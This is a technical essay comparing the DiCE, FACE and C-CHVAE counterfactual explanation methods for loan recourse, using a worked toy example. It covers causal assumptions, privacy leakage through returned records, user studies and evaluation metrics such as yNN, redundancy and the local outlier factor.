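In their paper on the CARLA library, Pawelczyk and colleagues sort counterfactual methods by how they treat relationships between features. Independence-based methods, such as DiCE, change each feature as though it were unrelated to the others. Dependence-based methods, which include FACE and methods that search an autoencoder's codes, such as C-CHVAE, take account of which values occur together. Causality-based methods require knowledge of which features affect which others, but DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE do not. All three also make assumptions about what makes a change small and how the records came to be in the dataset.

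### Which values occur together

DiCE uses only feature ranges and median absolute deviations (MADs) from the records. The classifier has usually been trained on the same records, so its predictions can give DiCE some information about how values combine. But a classifier learns only what helps it predict. The lender's model doesn't use years in the job, so it contains no information about how income varies with them.

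No record in the file is close to DiCE's first suggestion for the refused applicant, (1, 6), which means one year in the job and an income of 60,000 dollars. Both values occur in the file, but not together. A straight line fitted to the six records in the band predicts an income of about 22,000 dollars after one year, and the records typically lie about 12,500 dollars from the line. The suggested income is about 38,000 dollars above the line, or about three times the typical distance. The nearest record, (3, 8), is itself an outlier.

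FACE does not need a model of how features depend on each other. Each counterfactual is a complete record from the dataset, so it preserves any relationship between features, whether linear, curved or clustered. But FACE cannot produce counterfactuals in regions where the dataset has no records.

C-CHVAE can fill gaps because it fits a model of how features vary together. The model has a restriction of its own, in the form Pawelczyk and colleagues give the decoder:

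$$p(x^f\mid z,c,x^p)=\prod_d p(x^f_d\mid z,c,x^p)$$

Here xᶠ are the free features, xᵖ the immutable ones, z the code and c the cluster that the code belongs to. The product means that the decoder treats the free features as independent of each other given the code, the cluster and the immutable features. Any remaining connection between, say, income and debt has to be in the code, and a code that is too short will lose some of it. This form does not enforce rules that link two features, such as the rule that the highest of six monthly bills cannot be lower than the latest.

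The prior also gives every cluster the same probability regardless of a person's immutable features, although young and old applicants may well belong to different clusters. The encoder takes the immutable features as input and can correct for this, so this assumption probably matters less than the length of the code.

A badly fitted autoencoder can make C-CHVAE suggest points where there are no records. Suppose the autoencoder underfits the loan data and learns a straight line from (1, 3) to (8, 8) instead of the bent band. Income on this line reaches 50,000 dollars after 2.8 more years, so C-CHVAE returns about (3.8, 5). The nearest record, (5, 3.5), is 1.9 away, and the loan model rejects it. With the well-fitted decoder, the suggestion was (7.33, 5), which is 0.6 from a record.

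The search cannot detect the error, because all the codes it tries are within the training range. The poor fit also makes the advice look better, since (3.8, 5) is 3.4 from the applicant and (7.33, 5) is 6.6 away. Reconstruction errors would reveal the problem, because the line never comes closer than 2.3 to the record at (7, 4.5), so the decoder cannot reproduce that record.

### What counts as a small change

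DiCE divides the change in each feature by that feature's MAD, which determines how much changes in different features count relative to each other. In the loan data the MADs are 2 years for time in the job and 15,000 dollars for income, so one more year in the job counts as much as 7,500 dollars more income. This scaling has the advantage of not depending on the units of measurement, but it fails when a feature's MAD is zero. For example, if more than half of the people in a file have never missed a payment, the MAD of missed payments is zero, and the formula divides by zero.

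DiCE's distance for categorical features treats all changes within a feature as equal in size, so going from high school to a doctorate counts the same as going from high school to a year of college.

FACE lets the user choose the distance measure, which determines which records are close enough to share an edge and how long each edge is. With straight-line distance, both depend on the units. When the lender records income in tens of thousands of dollars, the outlier (3, 8) has no neighbour within 4.9. If the lender records the same incomes in thousands, the outlier becomes (3, 80) and is now the nearest neighbour of (8, 80), an ordinary approved borrower. The outlier is 5 from that borrower, while (8, 60) is 20 away. Putting all features on a common scale removes the dependence on units, but the scaling then sets how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another, just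 as the MAD does.

With plain distances as edge weights, a larger threshold ε also leads FACE to the outlier, as in the loan example at ε = 5. At ε = 5.4, FACE can go directly from the applicant to the outlier, and the advice is then to earn 50,000 dollars more within two years.

Kernel density weights prevent this. A density threshold for targets can too, but with a bandwidth of 1 it has to fall in the narrow range between the kernel estimates at the outlier (3, 8), which is 0.023, and at (8, 6), which is 0.030. The two estimates are close because each record contributes to the estimate at its own location. Leaving each record out of its own estimate gives a density of practically zero at (3, 8) and about 0.009 at (8, 6), which makes the outlier much easier to exclude.

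C-CHVAE also requires someone to choose a distance measure, because its search minimises the length of the shift between two codes. Pawelczyk and colleagues list among its merits that it needs no ad hoc distance measure for the input data, but they also say that the term regularising the codes "effectively plays the role of the distance function".

Training also uses a distance between profiles. If the decoder gives a feature a normal likelihood with a fixed standard deviation, training penalises the squared error divided by the variance. Halving the standard deviation makes an error in that feature count four times as much. The likelihoods therefore influence which differences between people the code preserves, and so which people get similar codes.

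The data do not determine the distances between codes either. For example, a two-dimensional code might have a single bell curve as its prior. Rotating every point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre leaves the bell curve unchanged. A decoder that first undoes this rotation will produce the same profiles with the same probabilities as before, but the distances between codes will be different. The nearest approved profile can therefore differ between two models that describe the data equally well.

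C-CHVAE uses a distance function that the user does not specify. This is convenient for data with many categories, but an applicant cannot ask for a change of job to count double. DiCE allows this through feature weights, and FACE allows it through a new graph.

### Who is in the file

Poyiadzi and colleagues' mathematical justification for FACE assumes that the records are independent draws from a single density. It also assumes that this density is Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit to how quickly it can change from one point to the next. A lender's data can easily break both assumptions. If one person applies three times, the three similar records make that region look denser than it is. If the lender accepts applications only from people aged 18 or over, the density drops abruptly to zero below 18.

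Categorical features depart further from FACE's assumptions. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only continuous distributions, although they say that FACE can still be used with discrete features. The kernel version has to estimate the density at points where nobody can be, such as halfway between owning and renting a home. If each category has its own column of zeros and ones, switching category moves a record by √2, or about 1.41, so any threshold ε below that makes every category immutable, whether or not the user intended it.

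Adding features makes close neighbours rare. Suppose records are spread evenly over a space where every feature runs from 0 to 1. With two features, a square containing 1% of the records covers 10% of each feature's range. With 20 features, the equivalent cube covers 79%. The records inside it have little in common, so moving from one to another is no longer a small change.

This may be one reason FACE often finds nothing. In *Simple Steps to Success* (2023), FACE succeeded in only 45% to 54% of cases on a credit-card default data set, depending on the classifier, while DiCE succeeded in at least 99%. A larger ε would presumably have raised FACE's success rate, but it would also have allowed longer jumps.

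C-CHVAE searches in fewer dimensions, which helps only if a few underlying factors account for most of the variation between people. If the features vary independently, a short code cannot represent them. Its networks also need enough records to learn from.

Rare groups are a problem for all three methods. If FACE treats three features as immutable, with two, five and ten possible values, the graph splits into as many as 100 separate parts. A file of 10,000 records then averages 100 per part, and uncommon combinations will have far fewer. If the density estimate also keeps the groups apart, densities for a group that makes up 2% of the file are a fiftieth of what they would be if everyone belonged to it. A single density threshold for the whole file could then exclude every approved person in the group. If edges are weighted by −log density, each unit of path length also adds 3.9 more to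 the total, so length matters relatively more and density less. Members of the group are therefore more likely to receive a path that crosses a gap in the data.

C-CHVAE trains its networks to minimize a loss summed over all records. A group with 2% of the records contributes only about 2% of the terms, so the decoder can fit that group badly without changing the total much. DiCE depends less on the sample, but its median absolute deviations (MADs) mainly describe the majority, and one extreme record can widen a feature's permitted range for everybody.

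### Differences between people and changes in one person

Even a large, representative dataset describes different people at one moment, while recourse requires one person to change over time. The band in the loan data could have arisen either because employers give people raises as they gain experience or because badly paid people leave their jobs, so that only the well paid are still there after eight years. In the second case, waiting would not raise the applicant's income. The records would be the same in both cases, so FACE and C-CHVAE would produce the same advice.

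A file like this does not even show that people only get older. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) found that on Adult-Income, 12% of DiCE's counterfactuals left a person at least as old as before, compared with 32% of FACE's and 48% of C-CHVAE's. FACE's use of whole records and C-CHVAE's use of a fitted model seem to have helped, but over half of C-CHVAE's suggestions still made people younger.

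The ranking was different on a larger census data set, where DiCE respected the rule more often than FACE (94% against 73%). Markou and colleagues also ran DiCE with its random search instead of gradient descent. The user can prevent violations of the rule in all three methods, for instance by freezing age, so the figures mainly show that the methods do not learn the rule from the data.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, extend this into a general objection to using counterfactuals as advice. They argue that the practice assumes that a person who makes the listed changes will end up with the counterfactual profile, and that a more distant profile takes more effort to reach. Both assumptions can fail when one feature affects another.

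In the paper's example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and approves the loan if the total reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is 25,000 short. The nearest counterfactual raises the savings to 30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to the savings, and the total again reaches 225,000. By the paper's measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as the extra savings, although it leads to a profile further from the original. Causal effects can also cancel out an improvement. A farmer who moves a rice field to higher ground for a better yield may get no benefit, because the higher field is colder.

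To work out such effects, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model. It has an equation for each feature, which calculates the feature from its direct causes and a noise term standing for everything else about the person. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the person's noise terms from their present features.
2. Replace the equations for the features the person acts on with the new values.
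3. Recalculate everything that depends on those features.

When the noise simply adds to the equation, a feature that the person does not act on becomes

$$x_i' = x_i + f_i(\text{causes after}) - f_i(\text{causes before})$$

Suppose that years in the job affect the loan applicant's income, so that income after a wait is 3 + f(years) − f(1), in tens of thousands of dollars. If f is the straight line fitted to the band, income rises by about 5,700 dollars a year and reaches 50,000 after 3.5 years. If f follows the band's bends, reaching 50,000 takes 6.3 years. If the band exists only because badly paid people leave, f is flat, and the applicant will never reach 50,000 by waiting.

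Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the features a counterfactual changes is, in general, guaranteed to produce its profile only if those features affect no others. DiCE's (1, 6) meets this condition more easily than C-CHVAE's (7.33, 5). If income does not affect years in the job, an applicant who raises only their income will reach (1, 6). To reach the C-CHVAE profile, the applicant must either control both features or wait and hope that their income rises to match. Meeting the condition does not make (1, 6) easier to attain, because an applicant who has to change employer to earn 60,000 will also change their years in the job.

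Karimi and colleagues also estimated that, for 50 people in the German-Credit data, advice based on the nearest counterfactual, which ignores causes, took 39% more effort on average than advice based on the causal model when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The direction of this result was certain in advance, because the causal method looks for the action that takes the least effort, and its options include the action based on the nearest counterfactual. The size of the difference is informative only if the causal equations are right, and they were estimated with linear regression. The study did not test FACE or C-CHVAE.

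### Testing DiCE against a known causal model

The three-step calculation above comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, tested DiCE on artificial data about students, with seven features and known causes. Smith trained a logistic regression to predict whether a student's result would be at least average. The test used three causal structures. In a chain, one feature affects a second, which affects the result. In a fork, one feature affects both another feature and the result. In a collider, a feature is an effect of other variables and has no influence on the result.

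For each structure, Smith took two DiCE counterfactuals for each of five students and calculated by hand how the changes would have affected the student's result. The calculated result contradicted the classifier's prediction for three of the ten counterfactuals in the chain, two in the fork and five in the collider. Smith calls the findings suggestive but not conclusive, and recommends a simulation with 500 to 1,000 cases.

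Ten conflicts in thirty is a poor measure of how often DiCE's recourse fails, because the test compared the prediction with the student's true result. Recourse succeeds if the classifier's decision changes, even when the classifier is wrong. In four of the five chain and fork conflicts, DiCE changed only features that affect the result directly, so those conflicts come from the classifier's errors or from unrecorded influences on the result. In the fifth, raising one grade also raised another, and the student's result rose to 79.08, barely above the average of 79.07.

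The collider results are more worrying because in several cases DiCE changed a feature that helped the classifier predict the outcome but had no effect on it. By the paper's equation, two more of these counterfactuals should have counted as conflicts, for a total of seven out of ten, since they changed only a feature that the outcome does not depend on. A loan applicant who followed such advice might be approved without becoming more likely to repay. FACE and C-CHVAE could make the same mistake, because people with good outcomes often share features that accompany those outcomes without causing them.

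### Causal models are rarely known

The main reply to the causal objection is that lenders seldom know the causal model. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that this is the main limitation of their approach. Pawelczyk and colleagues left causal methods out of the comparison in their CARLA paper for the same reason.

More data would not fully solve the problem. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if the features a person changes affect other features, recourse can in general be guaranteed only with the true equations. They construct two causal models that predict the same observations and the same results for every experiment, including randomised trials, but differ on what would have happened to a particular person.

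They then measured the effect of using a wrong model, using simulated loan applicants with seven features, including income, savings and education. Each method received the correct causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which, but had to estimate the equations. The table gives the share of recommendations that worked under the true equations.

| How the method estimated the equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
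|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Kernel regression, which can fit curves | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Gaussian process, which averages over many possible curves | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The columns show the classifiers that decided on the loans. With logistic regression, a plausible but wrong causal model failed four times out of five. The same could happen to the loan applicant. If income follows the bends of the band, an applicant who relied on the straight line and reapplied after three and a half years would be earning only about 34,000 dollars.

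The Gaussian process did better partly because it recommended an action only if the expected score exceeded the threshold by 2.5 standard deviations, a safety margin that accounted for uncertainty in its estimates. With logistic regression, its recommendations took about 14% more effort than those based on the true equations, which seems reasonable given that the advice works.

Karimi and colleagues also tested a version that uses conditional variational autoencoders, which are similar to the network in C-CHVAE. They train a separate one to predict each feature that has known causes from those causes, using a causal graph that the user has to supply. C-CHVAE trains a single network on all the features without such a graph, so it cannot distinguish a cause from an effect. All the methods in the simulation also assumed that no unrecorded factor affects two features at once, and a real lender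 could hardly be sure of that.

Causal methods cannot offer a guarantee in practice. DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE leave causes out, but using their profiles as advice still requires an assumption about what happens when a person acts. Users often have partial knowledge of this, such as that age only rises or that a degree takes time, and can build it into any of the three methods.

### Checking the assumptions

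| Assumption | Method | How to check it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features can change separately | DiCE | Predict each changed feature from the others and look for large gaps | Combinations that nobody has, such as (1, 6) |
| MADs and category counts reflect effort | DiCE | Ask applicants what is hard to change, then rerun with their weights | Difficult changes look small |
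| Records within ε of each other are similar | FACE | Vary ε and the scaling, and see whether the target changes | A jump to an outlier such as (3, 8), or no path at all |
| The file covers every group well | FACE and C-CHVAE | Count the records and approvals in each group, after removing repeat applications | No path, or unrealistic profiles, for people in rare groups |
| A short code captures how features vary together | C-CHVAE | Measure reconstruction errors on new records, by feature and by group | Profiles where there are no records, such as (3.8, 5) |
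| Similar codes mean an easy change | C-CHVAE | Retrain the autoencoder and compare the suggestions | Advice that depends on an accident of training |
| Acting on the advice leads to the suggested profile | All three | Follow the same people over time, and ask experts which features affect which | Wasted effort, or a second refusal |

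## What the person receives: a set, a path or a single profile

The refused loan applicant gets a different kind of answer from each method.

| Method | What the applicant receives | Change from (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | (1, 6) and (3, 6) | 30,000 dollars more income, either now or in two years |
| FACE | (8, 6), by way of (3, 3), (5, 3.5) and (7, 4.5) | 30,000 dollars more income and seven more years in the job |
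| C-CHVAE | (7.33, 5) | 20,000 dollars more income and 6.3 more years in the job |

DiCE's first profile raises income and leaves years in the job unchanged, so the applicant can tell that a higher income is enough. They could ask for a raise or look for better-paid work straight away. FACE and C-CHVAE change both features, so the applicant can't tell from their answers that the model ignores years in the job. An applicant who trusted FACE might wait seven years for a loan they could get immediately with just over 20,000 dollars of extra income. C-CHVAE gives the lowest income target, about 50,000 dollars, but the applicant would probably think the extra years were necessary too.

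These formats are only defaults. A user can ask DiCE for one profile or ten, and can get real records by using its KD-tree search. Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues point out in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that this search returns only training records. FACE can return several targets, each with its own path.

C-CHVAE could return a set by keeping every successful candidate from its last shell instead of only the nearest, but nothing in the search makes those candidates differ from one another. It could also produce a path by decoding a few codes between the applicant's and the final one. In the loan example, the decoded points would be (3, 3), (5, 3.5) and (7, 4.5), the same stops as FACE's, because the idealised decoder passes through those records.

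### Saying no to a suggestion

The applicant might reply, "I will not change jobs." The table shows how each method could handle this reply and two others. C-CHVAE's published search does not discard candidates for breaking such rules, but it works by sampling, so a programmer could easily add that check.

| Reply | DiCE | FACE | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will not change jobs" | Set a minimum of one year: same two profiles | Delete steps on which the years fall: same path | Discard candidates with fewer years: same profile |
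| "I need the loan this year" | Freeze the years: (1, 6) and (1, 8) | Delete steps on which the years change: no path | Make the years immutable and retrain: probably no answer |
| "I can't earn more than 55,000 dollars" | Cap income at 5.5: (1, 5.5) and (3, 5.5) | Delete records above 5.5: no target left | Discard candidates above 5.5: same profile |

FACE cannot return a counterfactual for the last reply because nobody in the dataset has an income between 50,000 and 55,000 dollars, even though the model would approve anyone in that range. When a feature becomes immutable, C-CHVAE has to retrain its networks, whereas DiCE and FACE can apply the new rule immediately.

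The first reply changes none of the answers, which is suspicious. DiCE still suggests (1, 6), although few people could double their income within a year without changing employer. The rule limits the values in the profile but not how the applicant reaches them. A limit on raises, say 10,000 dollars a year, would capture the refusal better. DiCE's box constraints can't express this limit because each one covers a single feature. A filter applied after the search would discard both profiles, since one requires a raise of 30,000 dollars at once and the other requires raises of 15,000 dollars a year.

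FACE can check the limit on every step. It would delete the step from (7, 4.5) to (8, 6), which needs 15,000 dollars in one year, and leave the applicant with no path. Raising ε from 2.3 to 4 would allow a direct step from (5, 3.5) to (8, 6), which passes because it averages about 8,300 dollars a year. The same rule can therefore forbid or allow the same overall change, depending on how the records split it into steps.

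In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues object to how existing methods collect preferences. They group DiCE with methods that make people choose from a large pool of options, which may not contain one that is easy for them. They group FACE with methods that require numerical constraints, although people can rarely put their preferences into numbers. DiCE's four profiles don't seem like a large pool, but it does select them without information about what the person would find easy. In one of the paper's examples, a lender advises an applicant to cut their monthly spending, unaware that the money pays for treatment for a recent illness.

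De Toni and colleagues' own method, PEAR, estimates how much effort each change would take a particular person. The person picks their preferred plan from two to four options, and PEAR uses the choice to update its estimate and make the next set of options as informative as possible. The researchers report that after a handful of these choices, PEAR's plans require up to 50% less effort than those of methods that ignore preferences.

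### FACE's path as a plan

FACE's path for the loan applicant looks like a timetable, with stops after two, four, six and seven years, but only because one of the two features measures time. A path through incomes, debts and savings would have no dates. Even here, if the path has to continue from (8, 6) to (8, 8), it adds 20,000 dollars without any time passing. These two records belong to different people with eight years in their jobs, who may never have had such a raise.

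Each point on a FACE path is the profile of a real person in the data, but the path doesn't show that anyone has moved from one profile to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues left that for later work to check. A step can also change several features at once, without giving the order in which to change them.

The order in which a person makes changes can matter a great deal. De Toni and colleagues give an example with two features, where the difficulty of changing the second depends on the current value of the first. Changing the first and then the second takes 3.5 units of effort. By the same equations, the reverse order takes 2.5. A single profile from DiCE or C-CHVAE gives no order. FACE gives one, but it is based on where the records lie, not on which change is easiest to make first.

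A plan should also be worth something if circumstances change halfway. The loan model refuses every profile on FACE's path except the last, so an applicant who loses their job after five years has gained nothing from the model's point of view. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* deals with this problem by comparing paths according to the options they keep open. Taking a full-time job, for example, may rule out a path that requires a degree. The paper's measure, opportunity potential, is the share of the way to one target that a person can travel while still getting closer to another. For straight paths it is

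$$l_{a,b}=\frac{z_a\cdot z_b}{z_a\cdot z_a}$$

where z_a and z_b are the changes needed to reach the two targets. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the fraction, but two identical targets would then score 0 instead of 1.)

In the loan example, reaching FACE's target requires the change (7, 3), and reaching DiCE's first profile requires (0, 3). Only the first 9/58 of the way to FACE's target, or about 0.16, also brings the applicant closer to DiCE's profile. After about 13 more months in the job, the applicant would be moving away from it. For the move to DiCE's profile, the share is 1, since all the extra income needed to reach (1, 6) also brings the applicant closer to FACE's target at (8, 6).

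The paper's program, FACELIFT, builds the same kind of nearest-neighbour graph as FACE. It finds the five or ten closest targets and returns the one with the highest average opportunity potential. On German-Credit, Adult-Income and a credit-default data set, FACE scored 0.31, 0.30 and 0.21 on this measure. FACELIFT, choosing from five targets, scored 0.61, 0.82 and 0.73, and its targets were only 3% to 16% farther away.

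The comparison favoured FACELIFT in two ways. FACELIFT was scored on the quantity it selects for, so it was bound to do well. Its alternatives were also its lower-ranked targets, which could lie close together, whereas the alternatives used to score FACE had to be at least one unit apart. A person heading for one of several neighbouring targets also approaches the others. One unit is a large gap on the credit-default data, where FACE's own targets were on average only 1.10 units from the person. The tests on these three data sets also put no limits on how features could change. They show that a slightly longer path can keep more options open, but the size of the benefit is doubtful.

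### Other people's records

FACE gives one customer the records of others. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) describes how a recipient could exploit this in an "explanation linkage attack". Removing names does not prevent the attack, because a combination of ordinary facts, such as age, sex and city, may fit only one person. Someone who knows those facts can identify the person and read the rest of the record.

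*Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) gives an invented example. A bank refuses a loan to Lisa, a 21-year-old woman in Brussels who earns 50,000 dollars, and tells her that she would have got it if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned 10,000 dollars more. Only one 24-year-old woman in the data, Fiona, lives in Antwerp. If Lisa can identify her, she learns that Fiona earns 60,000 dollars and, because the explanation left Lisa's relationship status unchanged, that Fiona is also single.

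A path exposes more people than a single record does. FACE shows the loan applicant four other records, and those in the middle are the easiest to identify. Two people in the file have the target's eight years in the job, but only one has seven. If the applicant knows that a colleague with seven years also applied to this lender, the path reveals that the colleague earns 45,000 dollars. The applicant could also guess that the lender refused the colleague, since the path would otherwise have ended there.

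To estimate the risk, Goethals counted how many people in six data sets had a unique combination of facts that an attacker might know. These people made up 3% of Adult-Income and 84% of German-Credit. The German-Credit figure assumes an attacker who knows eight things about everyone, including their job, property and housing, so it is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Goethals and colleagues propose giving ranges instead of exact values, so that each counterfactual could describe at least k people in the data. Lisa's explanation would then cover ages 24 to 27, which fits three women in Antwerp. But the model may not approve everyone within the range. In this example, it approves a woman with Fiona's other details at 24 and 25 but refuses her at 26 and 27, so half of the possible profiles are invalid.

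Using the real data gave better results than first anonymising the whole data set with a standard algorithm. With k = 10, the model approved an average of 85% to 100% of the profiles within the ranges, depending on the data set, compared with 64% to 100% for the anonymised data. The ranges make the explanations worse especially for minority groups, because finding ten similar people takes a wider range. Goethals generated the counterfactuals with NICE, another method that returns real records, so the results cover single records and not FACE's paths.

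DiCE has the same weakness if a user makes it return real records. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, set it up this way on census and heart-disease data. Every answer then contained training records, so they were easy to extract. The paper also tested whether an attacker could find out if a particular person was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive when the data come from a study of a disease. The attacker asks for that person's counterfactuals, then for the counterfactuals of those counterfactuals. If the person's own record comes back, they were in the data. This method was right more than 60% of the time in every test, compared with 50% for guessing.

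Synthetic profiles are safer, but they can still leak information. Goethals points out that a profile that differs only slightly from a real record may reveal most of it. Müssener and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Latent-CF, which, like C-CHVAE, uses an autoencoder. The attack identified with 73% accuracy whether a record had been in the training data. Attackers may not need access to the lender's model. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) adapted attacks designed for synthetic data and succeeded using only a set of counterfactuals. A lender that publishes many C-CHVAE or DiCE profiles should therefore not assume they are anonymous.

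### Evidence from users

Researchers have rarely tested which kind of answer helps people most. By 2021 they had published at least 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, but only 21% of the papers in the field had tested a particular method on users, and user studies had compared only seven methods with another method. Many of the studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation. Such a comparison can show that counterfactuals help, but not whether a set is better than a path. DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE also all depend on a mathematical distance, and user studies had not established which distance matches people's sense of how large a change is.

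In user studies at the University of Ulm in 2020, people preferred counterfactuals that changed two or three features to those that changed only one. This is some evidence against changing as few features as possible. It also suggests people may dislike counterfactuals from C-CHVAE, which changed every numerical feature for nearly everyone in Panagiotou and colleagues' tests.

A varied set can be hard to interpret. Fredes and Vitrià (2024), in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, show five DiCE profiles for a married 41-year-old man with a manual job and a school education, whom the model predicted to earn at most 50,000 dollars. They had let every feature vary. One profile changed his sex to female, and another changed his marital status to divorced and his job to a professional one. Three gave him more education, and two of those also cut his working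 week from 30 hours to 16 or 19, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that working less raises income.

Fredes and Vitrià had the language model GPT-4o turn such sets into plain advice. The model listed the likely reasons for the prediction and wrote code to count how many profiles supported each one. It then recommended education first, because three of the five profiles included it. This count is an unreliable measure of importance, since DiCE chooses profiles that differ from one another. The advice also included the claim that divorced people have higher incomes, with the caveat that changing marital status was not a practical recommendation.

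In a test of 100 cases, GPT-4o constructed a new profile from the advice, and the advice passed if the classifier predicted a high income for that profile. This can show whether the advice preserves the information in the set, but not whether a person would understand it or could act on it.

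## How comparisons measure the methods, and which versions they run

User studies are scarce, so researchers mostly compare counterfactual methods using scores that a program can calculate. The table shows such scores for the three suggestions to the refused loan applicant. FACE's suggestion is an existing record, so its nearest neighbour in the file is itself. The scores in brackets exclude that record.

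| Measure | Better score | DiCE, (1, 6) | FACE, (8, 6) | C-CHVAE, (7.33, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yNN as a share, 3 neighbours | Higher | 0.33 | 0.67 (0.33) | 0.33 |
| yNN as a distance, 3 neighbours | Lower | 3.1 | 1.3 (2.6) | 1.5 |
| Redundancy | Lower | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constraint violations, if years are immutable | Lower | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Local outlier factor, 2 neighbours | About 1 or lower | 1.20 | 0.86 (1.21) | 0.86 |
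| Log-density | Higher | −8.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |

### Two versions of yNN

In the CARLA paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues use yNN for the share of a counterfactual's nearest records that the model also classifies favourably:

$$\text{yNN}=1-\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j\in\text{kNN}(c_i)}\bigl|f(c_i)-f(x_j)\bigr|$$

The valid counterfactuals are c₁ to c_n, f is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and the inner sum covers the k records nearest to each counterfactual. CARLA uses k = 5, but the loan example has only seven records, so the table uses k = 3. Of the three records nearest to (1, 6), the model approves (3, 8) and refuses (1, 3) and (3, 3), so DiCE scores 1/3.

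All three suggestions would score 1/3 if FACE's record did not count as its own neighbour. With k = 5, counting the record this way gives FACE a score of at least 0.2, unless the program removes the returned record before looking for neighbours.

This yNN is a weak measure of plausibility because it ignores how far away the neighbours are. A borrower with eight years in the job and an income of a million dollars, (8, 100), scores a perfect 1 because the three nearest records are the three approved borrowers. Higher yNN scores therefore can't show that dependence-based methods produce fewer outliers, although Pawelczyk and colleagues take them as a sign of this. The score also depends on how common the favourable class is. About 93% of the people in Give Me Some Credit belong to it, compared with 24% in Adult-Income, so a record picked at random would usually score much higher on the credit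 data.

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, a benchmark with 27 methods, use the same name for the average distance to the nearest training records:

$$\text{yNN}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j\in\text{kNN}(c_i)}\lVert c_i-x_j\rVert$$

Lower scores are better here, and the million-dollar income scores about 93, compared with 3.1 for (1, 6). This version is closer to what plausibility means, but it favours FACE, because FACE returns an existing record and that record's distance to itself, zero, counts towards the score. In the loan example, that zero moves FACE from behind C-CHVAE to ahead of it.

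### Unnecessary and forbidden changes

Redundancy counts the changes a person could skip. For each changed feature, the program restores the factual value, leaves the rest of the counterfactual alone, and asks the model for a new decision:

$$\text{redundancy}=\sum_{j:\,c_j\neq x_j} f\bigl(c\text{ with }c_j\text{ restored to }x_j\bigr)$$

Restoring the years turns FACE's (8, 6) into (1, 6), which the model still approves, so the extra years add 1 to the count. Restoring the income leads to a refusal, so it adds nothing. DiCE's (1, 6) changes only the income, so its redundancy is 0.

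The measure penalises methods for keeping related features consistent. FACE's seven years count as redundant only because the model would also approve (1, 6), a profile that no record resembles. DiCE's restoration step also gives it a built-in advantage.

The redundancy count can mislead when either of two changes would be enough. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, and a counterfactual raises both. Each change is unnecessary if the other is made, so the redundancy is 2, but the person can skip only one. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they do not test combinations of changes.

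Constraint violation counts the immutable features that a counterfactual changes:

$$\text{violations}=\sum_{j\in\text{immutable}}\mathbf{1}[c_j\neq x_j]$$

If the lender declares years in the job immutable, the FACE and C-CHVAE suggestions in the table have one violation each. But both methods could have obeyed the rule if the user had specified it, so the score partly measures how well the software passes such rules to the method. CARLA's version of FACE can fix only binary features. In Give Me Some Credit, the only immutable feature is age, which is not binary, and nearly every FACE counterfactual in CARLA's tests changed it. The original algorithm's conditions function could have blocked these changes, though FACE would probably then have found fewer paths.

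### Outlier scores and density models

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares a profile's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. Let r(a) be the average distance from a to its k nearest records, except that no distance to a record b counts as less than b's distance to its own k-th neighbour. This lower limit makes the score less sensitive to very close pairs. Then

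$$\text{LOF}(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b\in\text{kNN}(c)}\frac{r(c)}{r(b)}$$

With k = 2, r is about 4.5 for DiCE's (1, 6). Its neighbours are the isolated (3, 8), with r about 5.0, and the applicant's own record, with r about 3.0. The LOF is the average of 4.5/5.0 and 4.5/3.0, or 1.2. Although (1, 6) is in an empty region, its LOF is close to the normal value of 1 because its neighbours are also far from other records. Seven records are too few for a reliable LOF, but the same effect can occur in sparse parts of a large file.

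The score also depends on which points the program searches for neighbours. If it searches only the counterfactuals, the LOF shows whether they resemble each other, not whether they resemble real people. Suppose a method recommends evenly spaced incomes between 60,000 and 70,000 dollars to 100 applicants with one year in the job. Nearly all of the resulting profiles would have an LOF of about 1, even if nobody in the data had a similar profile. DiCE's sets would tend to score badly on this test because the counterfactuals in each set are meant to differ.

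Another approach is to train a model of the data and ask how likely it makes each counterfactual. In CEL, Furman and colleagues use a masked autoregressive flow, a type of normalising flow, and fit it separately to each class that the classifier predicts. In its simplest form, the flow takes the features in order and gives each one a bell curve, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ that depend on the features before it:

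$$\log p(c)=-\sum_j\left[\frac12\left(\frac{c_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2+\ln\sigma_j+\frac12\ln 2\pi\right]$$

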